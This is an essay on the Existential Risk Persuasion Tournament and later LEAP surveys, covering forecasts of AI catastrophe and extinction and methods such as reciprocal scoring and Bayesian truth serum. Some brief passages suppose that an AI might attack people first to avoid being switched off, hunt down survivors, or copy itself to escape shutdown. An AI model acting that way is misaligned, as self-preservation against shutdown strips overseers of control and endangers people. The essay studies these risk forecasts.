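The Forecasting Research Institute designed the XPT to see whether superforecasters and experts on existential risk could reach agreement by debating each other. The participants had four months, a shared online platform and cash prizes for being persuasive, but the two groups disagreed almost as much at the end as at the start. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-run questions had resolved. The results give some indication of who understood AI better in 2022, but very little of who is right about the danger.

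### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Hadshar reverses these two figures in a summary written with the institute, but a table in the same summary shows that 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI, and the others in nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general.

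The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "risk from AI" for anything from annoyance to human extinction. They defined catastrophe as the death of 10% of humanity, the usual threshold, and extinction as a world population below 5,000, which would include a few thousand survivors on a remote island.

Participants first made forecasts privately. They then joined separate teams of experts or superforecasters and revised their answers. Next, the organisers merged these into mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants had to explain their reasoning throughout, and they wrote more than five million words. All of them forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as the cost of training the largest AI model.

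Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. The organisers also paid for accuracy on some nearer events, such as a small pandemic. For the distant questions, they rewarded the people who best predicted other participants' forecasts. No prize depended on whether humanity survives, so nobody had a financial reason to put the risk of extinction at zero.

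### What the two groups predicted

The table gives the median forecasts for disasters caused by AI.

| By the end of | Catastrophe: AI experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: AI experts | Extinction: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' probability of extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters', but their probability of extinction by 2100 was only eight times as high, so the two groups disagree partly about how soon extinction could happen.

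Experts and superforecasters both gave a chance of about 0.004% that something outside human control, such as an asteroid, would cause extinction by 2100. These are the risks with usable base rates. Experts were more worried about nuclear war, giving it a 0.5% chance of causing extinction by 2100, compared with the superforecasters' 0.07%. For all causes together, the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 1% and 9%.

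Superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, and AI a 2.13% chance. But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Dividing the median forecasts for extinction by those for catastrophe implies, roughly, that 18% of AI catastrophes would go on to wipe out humanity, compared with 2% of nuclear ones. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), Scott Alexander suggests this is because people in bunkers and on remote islands would survive a nuclear war, whereas an AI could deliberately hunt survivors down.

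Individual forecasters disagreed far more than the medians suggest. In the first stage, superforecasters' answers on extinction by AI by 2030 ranged from zero to 21.9%, while the group's final median was one in a million. A confidence interval for the median can also hide this spread. A reader commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 announcement noticed that, for extinction from all causes, the top of the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median was only twice the bottom. Another commenter explained that the interval shows how precisely the sample estimates the median rather than how far apart the forecasters are.

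According to the same discussion, Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an outstanding record, and the forecasting site Metaculus both gave higher estimates of AI risk than the median superforecaster. Metaculus's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in summer 2022 to 15% a year later, although Alexander suspects that the site attracts people who already worry about existential risk. Within the XPT, the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk.

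People who gave high probabilities for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, so worry seems to be a general trait. Karger thinks this may reflect different beliefs about how fragile the world is, which an argument about AI alone would be unlikely to change.

### Why so few people changed their minds

AI experts put the probability of extinction by AI by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 0.5%, before they had seen anyone else's answers. By the end, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Both groups had lowered their forecasts, so the superforecasters had, if anything, moved away from the experts. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he put little weight on even this much convergence. The significance test treats the forecasts as independent,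 and news about AI safety may have reassured the experts.

Several participants blame the format. Teammates, most of them anonymous, argued in comment threads. One participant remembered spending 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, thought the organisers should have concentrated the debate on a few questions, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability, instead of spreading it over 59. He also noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with.

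A better format would probably have helped only slightly. The 22 people in the institute's follow-up project dealt solely with AI, and they barely converged either.

Karger and colleagues offer another explanation in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where no result would soon prove them wrong. Months of shared arguments should have changed participants' views if they had been reasoning ideally. In support of their explanation, the researchers report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These believers also overestimated other participants' long-run forecasts.

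The contrast between long-run and short-run forecasts can also be reasonable, because someone who expects AI to become lethal in the 2050s has no reason to predict anything odd for 2024. Overestimating other people's worry is a clearer mistake, though it shows poor judgement of people, not necessarily of AI. The lack of feedback should also affect sceptics, who will go just as long without learning whether they were wrong.

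Recruitment may explain some of the gap that existed before the debate. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The research team had advertised for participants on the movement's forum, in *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. But selection could also have narrowed the gap. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong, and some of the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to join.

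The participants' written arguments suggest a more substantial disagreement about what would happen once AI became powerful. McCluskey found that many superforecasters thought recent progress was hype, but as a group they still expected advanced AI by 2060, compared with 2046 for the AI experts. The two groups disagreed much more about its effects, with AI experts giving a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100 and superforecasters giving 2% or 3%.

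On extinction, sceptics argued that millions of people live in places so remote that killing them would not be worth an AI's effort. They also expected people to defend themselves and governments to keep AI out of critical systems. Worried participants replied that AI might attack first to stop people switching it off, or use up resources that humans need. They expected companies and governments to hand critical systems over to AI because doing so would be efficient, and added that an AI might need to succeed only once.

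A survey after the tournament seemed to test whether the timing of AGI was the main issue. Participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming that AGI would arrive by 2070. The median superforecaster answered 1% and the median AI expert 6%. The same superforecasters had earlier given 0.225% for extinction by AI, and the same experts about 2%, so Hadshar concludes that assuming AGI more than quadrupled the superforecasters' estimate. But the new question asked about extinction from any cause, not only AI. In the main tournament, the median superforecaster and the median expert had also given 1% and 6% for extinction from all causes, without assuming AGI. The increase may therefore come entirely from the change of wording.

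The two groups were much closer on what to do. When the organisers asked them to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks, both gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a larger share than AI only when they divided an imaginary $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks, and only in the survey after the tournament.

### How the first forecasts turned out

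The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which covered AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or roughly the 3rd percentile.

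Individual participants did not beat two simple forecasting rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

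The no-change rule gives every unprecedented catastrophe a probability of zero, so its success is no reason to apply it to existential risk.

The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would help show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but it found correlations close to zero between accuracy and beliefs about each of the long-term risks. Karger had earlier compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that they gave similar answers to the short-run questions. If both groups make the same predictions for 2024, the results can't show which group forecasts better, so the near-zero correlations don't mean that worried and sceptical forecasters are equally reliable about extinction.

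Experts and superforecasters did differ on the questions about AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
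| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each outcome, and multiplying the results, gives

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65.

If the four outcomes were independent, an observer who began evenly split over which group was better at forecasting AI should now favour the experts by 65 to 1. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in AI, so together they may provide little more evidence than one alone, which would favour the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Even the experts gave the actual outcomes an average chance of only one in four.

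Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Some of their advantage on AI may come from a general optimism about their own subjects, which happened to suit a field that was speeding up.

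### Forecasts of AI progress up to late 2026

The median superforecaster in the XPT expected the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and the median expert about $65 million. By the summer of 2023, a leak had already put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million.

Alexander wrote in November 2026 that the best human and AI forecasters had underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. His latest example was the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In the summer of 2026, forecasters gave AI about a 5% chance of solving one that year. In November, a proof produced with AI appeared for one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis.

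One such miss proves little, because even a well-calibrated forecaster should see one in twenty of their 5% events happen. It counts for more alongside the olympiad, since both forecasts were too low and both concerned mathematics. But people who collect surprises tend to overlook the forecasts that went well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasts with results on five benchmarks. The median forecast was about right on two, covering AI research engineering and advanced mathematics, and fairly close on two others, covering computer use and software repair. It was 20 percentage points too low on the fifth, Cybench, which tests cybersecurity skills. Epoch AI suspects that some forecasters missed because they didn't extend the existing trend, the simple rule that individuals in the XPT couldn't beat.

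A more recent check comes from the LEAP panel's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). One question used a measure from METR, a research group that tests AI models. It is the length of the software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take to do them. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

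The experts' answers also imply a sharp slowdown. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months is about 1.2 doublings. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes another 1.2, so at the same pace AI would reach eight-hour tasks around September 2027. The median expert put this at 2030, the superforecasters at 2028 and the public at 2037. The pace could slow, but in 2022 XPT sceptics also expected it to.

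The same survey asked about AGI, defined as a system that does nearly all non-physical work better than a top-tenth professional, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050. This implies only about a 40% chance by 2050, though the institute summarises the experts' median forecast as AGI by 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047 on the same assumption.

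In the XPT, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than AI experts did, but in LEAP they expect it three years sooner than experts. The two studies used different definitions and panels, so the reversal may not be real. However, when LEAP asked the same people the same question nine months apart, superforecasters revised their views faster than experts did. The question used a scale of technological impact on which electricity is level 8 and the rise of humans is level 10. Superforecasters' average expectation for AI in 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

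### Risk if progress is slow or rapid

LEAP's ninth wave, held from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered the dangers of AI, after earlier waves on its progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median probabilities of an AI-related catastrophe, defined as in the XPT, under two scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

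| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes this as roughly a fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel attributed the increase mainly to rapid progress leaving governments and society less time to adapt.

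The median AI expert in the XPT gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, without assuming any particular speed of AI progress. That is higher than LEAP's figure even for rapid progress, although AI has advanced much faster since 2022 than the XPT's experts expected. The lower figure is weak evidence that experts have become less worried, because the two panels differ. LEAP's includes economists, industry leaders and policy researchers, whereas the XPT drew heavily on effective altruists. This difference could easily have affected the estimates more than four years of news about AI.

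With rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Some panellists thought AI would soon play a part in so many dangers that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others considered the main non-AI dangers serious in their own right.

Superforecasters consider smaller disasters likely, giving a 70% chance that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Experts gave 62% and the public 35%. Both superforecasters and experts put even odds on such an event occurring by 2035 if it occurs at all, so their overall probabilities for that date are about 35% and 31%. Respondents most often expected an AI error in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack.

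A forecaster can, without contradiction, expect a serious accident and still think a global catastrophe very unlikely. Some panellists argued that smaller disasters would warn governments and prompt them to step in before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. On that view, early accidents make the worst outcomes less likely. A forecaster who doubts that governments would react in time should instead take such accidents as a sign that catastrophe is more likely.

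### Does underestimating progress mean underestimating risk?

One argument that it does follows from LEAP's own numbers. Suppose a forecaster considers only the slow and rapid scenarios and gives rapid progress a 20% chance. Using the experts' medians, the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%.

If the news from AI labs raises the chance of rapid progress to 60%, the risk becomes 6.8%. Forecasters who keep underestimating progress will therefore keep underestimating risk, provided they agree that rapid progress is dangerous. A related argument is that people who gave a 2.3% chance to something that happened within three years evidently understood AI poorly, and should be less confident in the other low probabilities they give about it.

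The counterargument is that most sceptics' low estimates had never depended on AI staying weak. In the follow-up with 22 participants, the sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics' estimates were low because of what they believed would happen next, and a gold medal in mathematics has little bearing on whether governments will regulate AI or whether AI would make the effort to kill people in remote places. Powerful AI might also help researchers make AI safer. When the institute went back to a few XPT forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most didn't want to change their answers.

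Even a large correction for the speed of AI progress would leave most of the disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts in place. In 2023 Astral Codex Ten scaled up the superforecasters' estimates in line with the change in Metaculus forecasts and got a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, more than double their original figure but well below the AI experts' 12%.

The sceptics' defence is stronger for 2100 than for earlier dates. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.03% by 2050 and didn't expect advanced AI until 2060. Their 2050 forecast therefore depended partly on AI being too weak to be dangerous for most of the period. If advanced AI arrives in the 2030s, that reason no longer holds, even if the superforecasters are right about how well people will cope. Their 0.38% forecast for 2100 is less affected by an early arrival, because it already allowed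 for about 40 years of advanced AI.

The XPT's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One of them is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

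## Scoring forecasts that cannot be checked

The XPT's organisers can wait until 2030 to see whether Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists, but they can't wait until 2100 to reward good forecasts of extinction. If humanity died out, nobody would be left to pay the prizes, and if it survived, the money would still come too late to motivate forecasters now. At an interest rate of 4%, a $1,000 prize due at the end of 2100 is worth about $55 today, and few people would do much extra work for a better chance of winning $55.

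### Markets and bets on extinction

A ticket that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct by a given date should trade near zero, because nobody could collect on it. A ticket that pays $1 if humanity survives until then should cost the same as a government bond that pays $1 on that date. Its buyers lose their money only if everyone dies, and in that case the bond would be useless to them too.

An actual market price might still stay a few cents above zero, because traders have little reason to correct it. Someone who sells a ten-year extinction ticket for 3 cents has to set aside 97 cents of their own to cover the $1 payout, and earns about 0.3% a year, less than a bond would pay. A price of 3 cents is therefore no evidence that traders see a 3% chance of extinction.

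A global catastrophe would leave survivors, but the market prices of bets on one would still be hard to interpret. Suppose a trader sees a 6% chance of catastrophe and, if it happens, a one-in-three chance that both he and the exchange survive. He should pay at most 2 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the catastrophe occurs, and less if he expects shops to stop accepting dollars. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues prefer polls to markets for long-range questions, partly because polls have tended to be more accurate on questions that stay open for months or years.

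A believer and a sceptic can bet on extinction, even though nobody could collect afterwards, if the sceptic pays now and the believer pays back a larger sum later if everyone is still alive. Suppose the sceptic pays $100, which would grow to $148.02 in ten years in a safe bond paying 4% a year. If he puts the ten-year risk of extinction at 0.1%, he breaks even when the believer promises him $148.17, which is $148.02 divided by 0.999. A believer who puts the risk at 10% can promise up to $164.47 before she expects to lose. Both expect to gain from any repayment between those two sums.

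This arrangement gives the believer money while she can still spend it, and the terms she accepts are some evidence of what she believes. But a repayment of $164.47 gives the sceptic a return of only 5.1% a year, about one percentage point more than the bond. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that she won't repay him, no deal is possible. He has reason to worry, because she gains from the bet only by spending the money before the world ends. She could also borrow from a bank, which wouldn't be able to collect after an extinction either.

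For smaller risks, the break-even interest rate barely changes with the chance of extinction. Raising that chance from 0.1% to 1% over ten years changes the rate by only 0.09 percentage points. The bet also doesn't test who was right, because the sceptic will get his money nine times out of ten even if the believer's 10% estimate is correct.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

An organiser could instead rely on forecasters to be honest. Discussing the XPT, Astral Codex Ten argued that at some point you just have to trust reasonable people with good track records to say what they think. But an honest forecaster may still not bother to do the research.

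*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to pay forecasters for their effort without waiting for the outcome. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and splits them into two independent groups. Each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median, so the organiser can pay them within days.

The idea behind reciprocal scoring goes back to John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared investing to a newspaper beauty contest in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers choose. Unlike those readers, who need not care who is beautiful, forecasters are supposed to care about the truth, because they are predicting people who usually find it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes this as a Schelling point, an answer people settle on when they have to coordinate without talking. If everyone expects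 the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to choose.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing could also all settle on an answer that takes little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters predicting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three answers match.

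If Anna and Bob both say 0, Charlie wins by saying 0 and gets nothing for any other answer. The same is true for Anna and Bob, so three zeros are an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own answer. Three answers of 100 million are also an equilibrium, as are three of 500 million. The organiser doesn't know the right answer, so can't tell whether the forecasters have settled on it.

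Now suppose that Anna always does the work, and that Bob and Charlie know somebody in the game does, even if they don't know who. Anna will answer 500 million. Bob and Charlie can win only by matching her, so they have to do the modelling too, and the two lazy equilibria disappear. This assumes that the prize is worth the effort, and that everyone who works hard expects the others who work hard to reach the same answer.

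Anna has this power because a single mismatch means nobody wins the prize. She would lose that power under the rule that Karger and colleagues recommend for real tournaments, which pays people by the squared distance between their answer and the other group's median. If eleven members of a group of twelve say 0 and one says 500 million, the median is 0. It takes seven honest members to move it to 500 million. In practice, forecasters have to believe that most of the other group is working in good faith, which is a good reason to recruit people with reputations to protect.

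### The two studies

In Study 1, Karger and colleagues tested whether reciprocal scoring makes people less accurate than ordinary scoring does. In June 2021, they asked 1,284 online participants ten questions that would resolve within four weeks, such as the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID cases in India. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group competed on accuracy for $100 prizes, under a rule the researchers described as a Brier score. Another competed for the same prizes on how closely their forecasts matched those of a panel of superforecasters. The control group entered a lottery for the money, so accuracy earned them nothing. A separate panel of 17 superforecasters answered the same questions.

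The table shows each group's median error, measured in standard deviations of the control group's errors. Lower is better, and zero is the control group's mean error.

| Group | People | Error of the best guess | Error across the whole range | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Scored against real outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
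| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

For best guesses, reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring, and both beat having no incentive by nearly a fifth of a standard deviation. Participants also gave values that they thought the answer had a 5%, 25%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. When the researchers scored these too, reciprocal scoring was slightly but significantly worse than ordinary scoring (*p* = 0.03), though still better than no incentive.

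This is good evidence that people work about as hard to predict a respected panel's forecasts as to predict real events. It is weaker evidence for the two-group method, because the participants were predicting superforecasters who were competing to match real outcomes, rather than another group like their own. A panel forecasting extinction would have no outcome to match. The questions also came with links to historical data, so everyone could start from the same sensible number.

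For Study 2, in the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters and gave them two weeks to predict American deaths from COVID. The teams first predicted deaths with no sudden change of policy, then deaths if the government immediately introduced each of 13 policies, two of which were bundles of several measures.

The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They thought a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives that year, about 48,000. They expected the stay-at-home order alone to save 27,500. They ranked a $20 billion vaccine prize last, expecting it to save no lives in 2020.

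Later research supports parts of this ranking. One study of 114 areas in Europe found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, and the forecasters had ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second from last. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues reply that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones. That may be true, but the disagreement also shows how hard the ranking is to check, even afterwards.

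The forecasts of total deaths are easier to check, and as a group they were far too low. The forecasters had excellent records and a financial reason to predict each other well. Their median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, but nearly 379,000 people died. For 2021 the median was 110,000, and the typical forecaster gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. By 29 September the country had recorded almost 317,000, nearly three times the median forecast for the whole year.

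### Bayesian truth serum

Reciprocal scoring belongs to a family of methods called peer prediction, which use other people's answers in place of the truth. Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, is the best-known alternative. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. An answer then earns

ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share),

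where the average is a geometric mean, and people get a further reward for predicting the shares well.

Suppose 1,000 AI researchers say whether AI has more than a 5% chance of causing extinction this century. On average they predict that 20% will say yes, and 30% actually do. Each researcher who said yes scores ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and each who said no scores ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. The minority scores higher because its view was more common than the researchers predicted. If the organiser had rewarded agreement with the majority instead, the minority would have scored lower.

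Rewarding answers that prove more common than the group predicted encourages honesty, because people tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. A worried researcher expects worry to be more common than the average person predicts, and a sceptic expects the same of scepticism, so each expects to score highest by answering truthfully. The proof requires a large group whose members share the same starting assumptions about how common each opinion is. Choice-matching, a later, related method, instead bases part of a person's score on how well the people who gave the same answer predicted the group's answers. Someone who lies is grouped with people who hold a different opinion, and will probably expect their predictions to be less accurate.

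Karger and colleagues cite experiments in which Bayesian truth serum made people more honest in online surveys. The method would be useful for finding out what AI researchers really think, particularly if their employers would prefer a different answer. Unlike reciprocal scoring, it doesn't reward people for giving someone else's view. But it can't be used to check whether sincere answers are correct, however many people give them.

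### What happens to shared mistakes and private evidence

Reciprocal scoring can't detect a mistake that both groups make. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* concedes that agreement between groups may reflect shared misconceptions, and calls these scores a "silver standard" compared with the gold standard of real outcomes.

Reciprocal scoring can reward the less accurate forecaster, as the XPT's question about the mathematical olympiad illustrates. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level by 2025. Three years before the outcome could be known, scoring by squared distance from that figure would have given a forecaster who said 60% an error of 0.33, and one who said 2% an error of almost zero. After AI won gold, their Brier scores would have been 0.16 and 0.96, reversing their ranking. Experts also underestimated AI progress, so scoring against their forecasts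 instead wouldn't have helped much.

Karger and colleagues respond to this worry by using people with strong records, who should have fewer biases for others to anticipate. That works best on the kinds of questions where they earned those records. For extinction, the answer depends largely on the choice of group. A forecaster who wants to match the XPT's superforecasters should give a 0.38% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and one who wants to match its AI experts should give 3%, regardless of what they believe themselves. Those figures are now public. The 2022 report describes it as critical that forecasters can't know the other team's views in advance, so publishing one tournament's results makes the next one easier to game.

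Private evidence causes a different problem. In the 2021 paper's formal model, a forecaster cares about the truth and about the prize, and tries to minimise

α(*f* − θ)² + π(*f* − *f̄*)²,

plus the cost of her effort. Here *f* is her forecast, θ is the truth, *f̄* is the average of the other forecasts, α is how much she cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize. Her best forecast is a weighted average of what she thinks is true and what she thinks the others will say. The paper assumes that each person has independent evidence and that nobody starts with any view of the answer. Her own evidence is then her best guide to both quantities, so she reports it honestly, and a larger prize makes her work harder.

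But people who forecast extinction do start with views in common. Suppose everyone has seen a published estimate of 1%, and one forecaster finds evidence that points to 5%. She trusts the two equally, so she believes 3%. She expects the other group's evidence to point to about 3% as well, but they will average it with the published 1% and say 2%. To win the prize, she should also say 2%. If they reason in the same way, they will say 1.5%, and her best answer falls again. If the forecasters care only about the prize, this continues until everyone reports 1% and the organiser learns nothing that wasn't already public. If they all care equally about the prize and the truth, she reports about 2.3%.

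Karger and colleagues would deal with this by using large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same evidence, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. For a team of 12, like those in Study 2, the chance is 28%. For 50 people who each have a 1% chance of finding it, the chance is 61%. Enough of the other team must also find the evidence convincing, since one person changing their forecast won't move the median.

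Of the 19 participants in Study 2 who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed and seven said they sometimes hadn't. Those seven put the average difference between their forecasts and their beliefs at about 15%, which would turn a forecast of 3% into roughly 2.6% or 3.5%. That is small compared with the disagreements about AI, but the reasons are more worrying than the size of the difference. Seven people had treated their own team's median, which the website displayed, as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Four had allowed for bias in the other team, and three thought they had information that team lacked.

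The paper's remedies for laziness and cheating are mostly practical. Organisers can require visible contributions to team discussions, give prizes for good explanations, keep the teams anonymous and add more teams to make collusion harder. These measures should help with effort, but they don't help a forecaster who has worked hard and reached an unpopular conclusion.

One variant doesn't rely on a neutral panel, since there may not be one. Karger and colleagues describe a proposal to test forecasters on how well they can predict the views of four rival schools of thought about China. An organiser could similarly pay people to predict the views of both worried and sceptical forecasters of AI risk. This would identify people who understand both sides, though it wouldn't produce a single probability.

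### Does predicting others well make someone right?

Intersubjective accuracy is skill at predicting other people's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the XPT participants who were best at this gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. A comment under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives this as one reason to favour the tournament's low estimates over Samotsvety's higher ones, since people who predict others well may also predict the world well.

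People who are good at reciprocal scoring tend to be more accurate on short-range questions, though the Forecasting Research Institute considers it unclear whether the same is true for long-range questions.

However, the pattern could also appear without any difference in skill. In a group of 100 forecasters, 70 might put the risk at 0.5% and 30 at 10%, with everyone assuming that other people think as they do. The group's median would be 0.5%, so the 70 sceptics would predict it perfectly and the 30 worriers would miss badly. If the numbers were reversed, the worriers would look like the better judges. Experts dropped out of the XPT at a much higher rate than superforecasters, who made up the majority by the end. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts, as we would expect if people assume that others share their views.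 The effect of this assumption would be weaker when people had to predict the forecasts of experts and superforecasters separately.

The squared-distance rule from the 2021 paper also favours low guesses when probabilities are small. Suppose the median to predict is 0.38%. A guess of 0.001% is too low by a factor of 380 and a guess of 3% is too high by a factor of eight, yet the 3% guess gets a penalty nearly 50 times as large.

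Accuracy on the XPT questions that have resolved had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so those questions can't settle whether low estimates reflect better judgement. The 2022 report proposes a more direct test. It would pair each long-range question with a reciprocal one and measure how quickly the two kinds of accuracy diverge over the years. The report projects that the accuracy of reciprocal forecasts would decline more slowly, because people get feedback on them within days, but it describes these projections as hypothetical.

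## Conditional forecasts and early indicators

Events in the next few years can provide evidence about a forecast for 2100 if forecasters state now how those events would change their estimates. Forecasters get that evidence as soon as an event happens, or when it fails to happen by its deadline.

### What an indicator is worth

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%. She sees a 20% chance that a particular warning sign will appear by 2030, such as an AI system that can copy itself to other computers and avoid being switched off. If it appears, she will raise her estimate to 15%. If it doesn't, she will lower it to 2.5%. Her numbers fit together, because

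0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 5%.

If the left side had come to 7%, her current estimate should already be 7%. This rule limits what a sceptic can expect to learn. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't, without contradiction, also see more than a 10% chance of evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%, because that chance alone would put today's estimate above 0.1%.

Her estimate will rise by 10 percentage points or fall by 2.5, so the expected size of the change is

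0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 4 percentage points.

Half of the expected change in the forecaster's estimate comes from the case where the warning sign does not appear. A few years without the sign would change her estimate less than seeing it would, but that outcome is four times as likely.

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute call this kind of expected change the value of information. They mostly measure it as the improvement a forecaster expects in her own log score on the long-range question. They use a logarithmic scale because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. A forecaster who gives a probability of 5% expects a penalty of 0.199 nats. She expects the penalty to fall to 0.178 once she learns whether the sign has appeared, so learning this would remove about 10% of her uncertainty.

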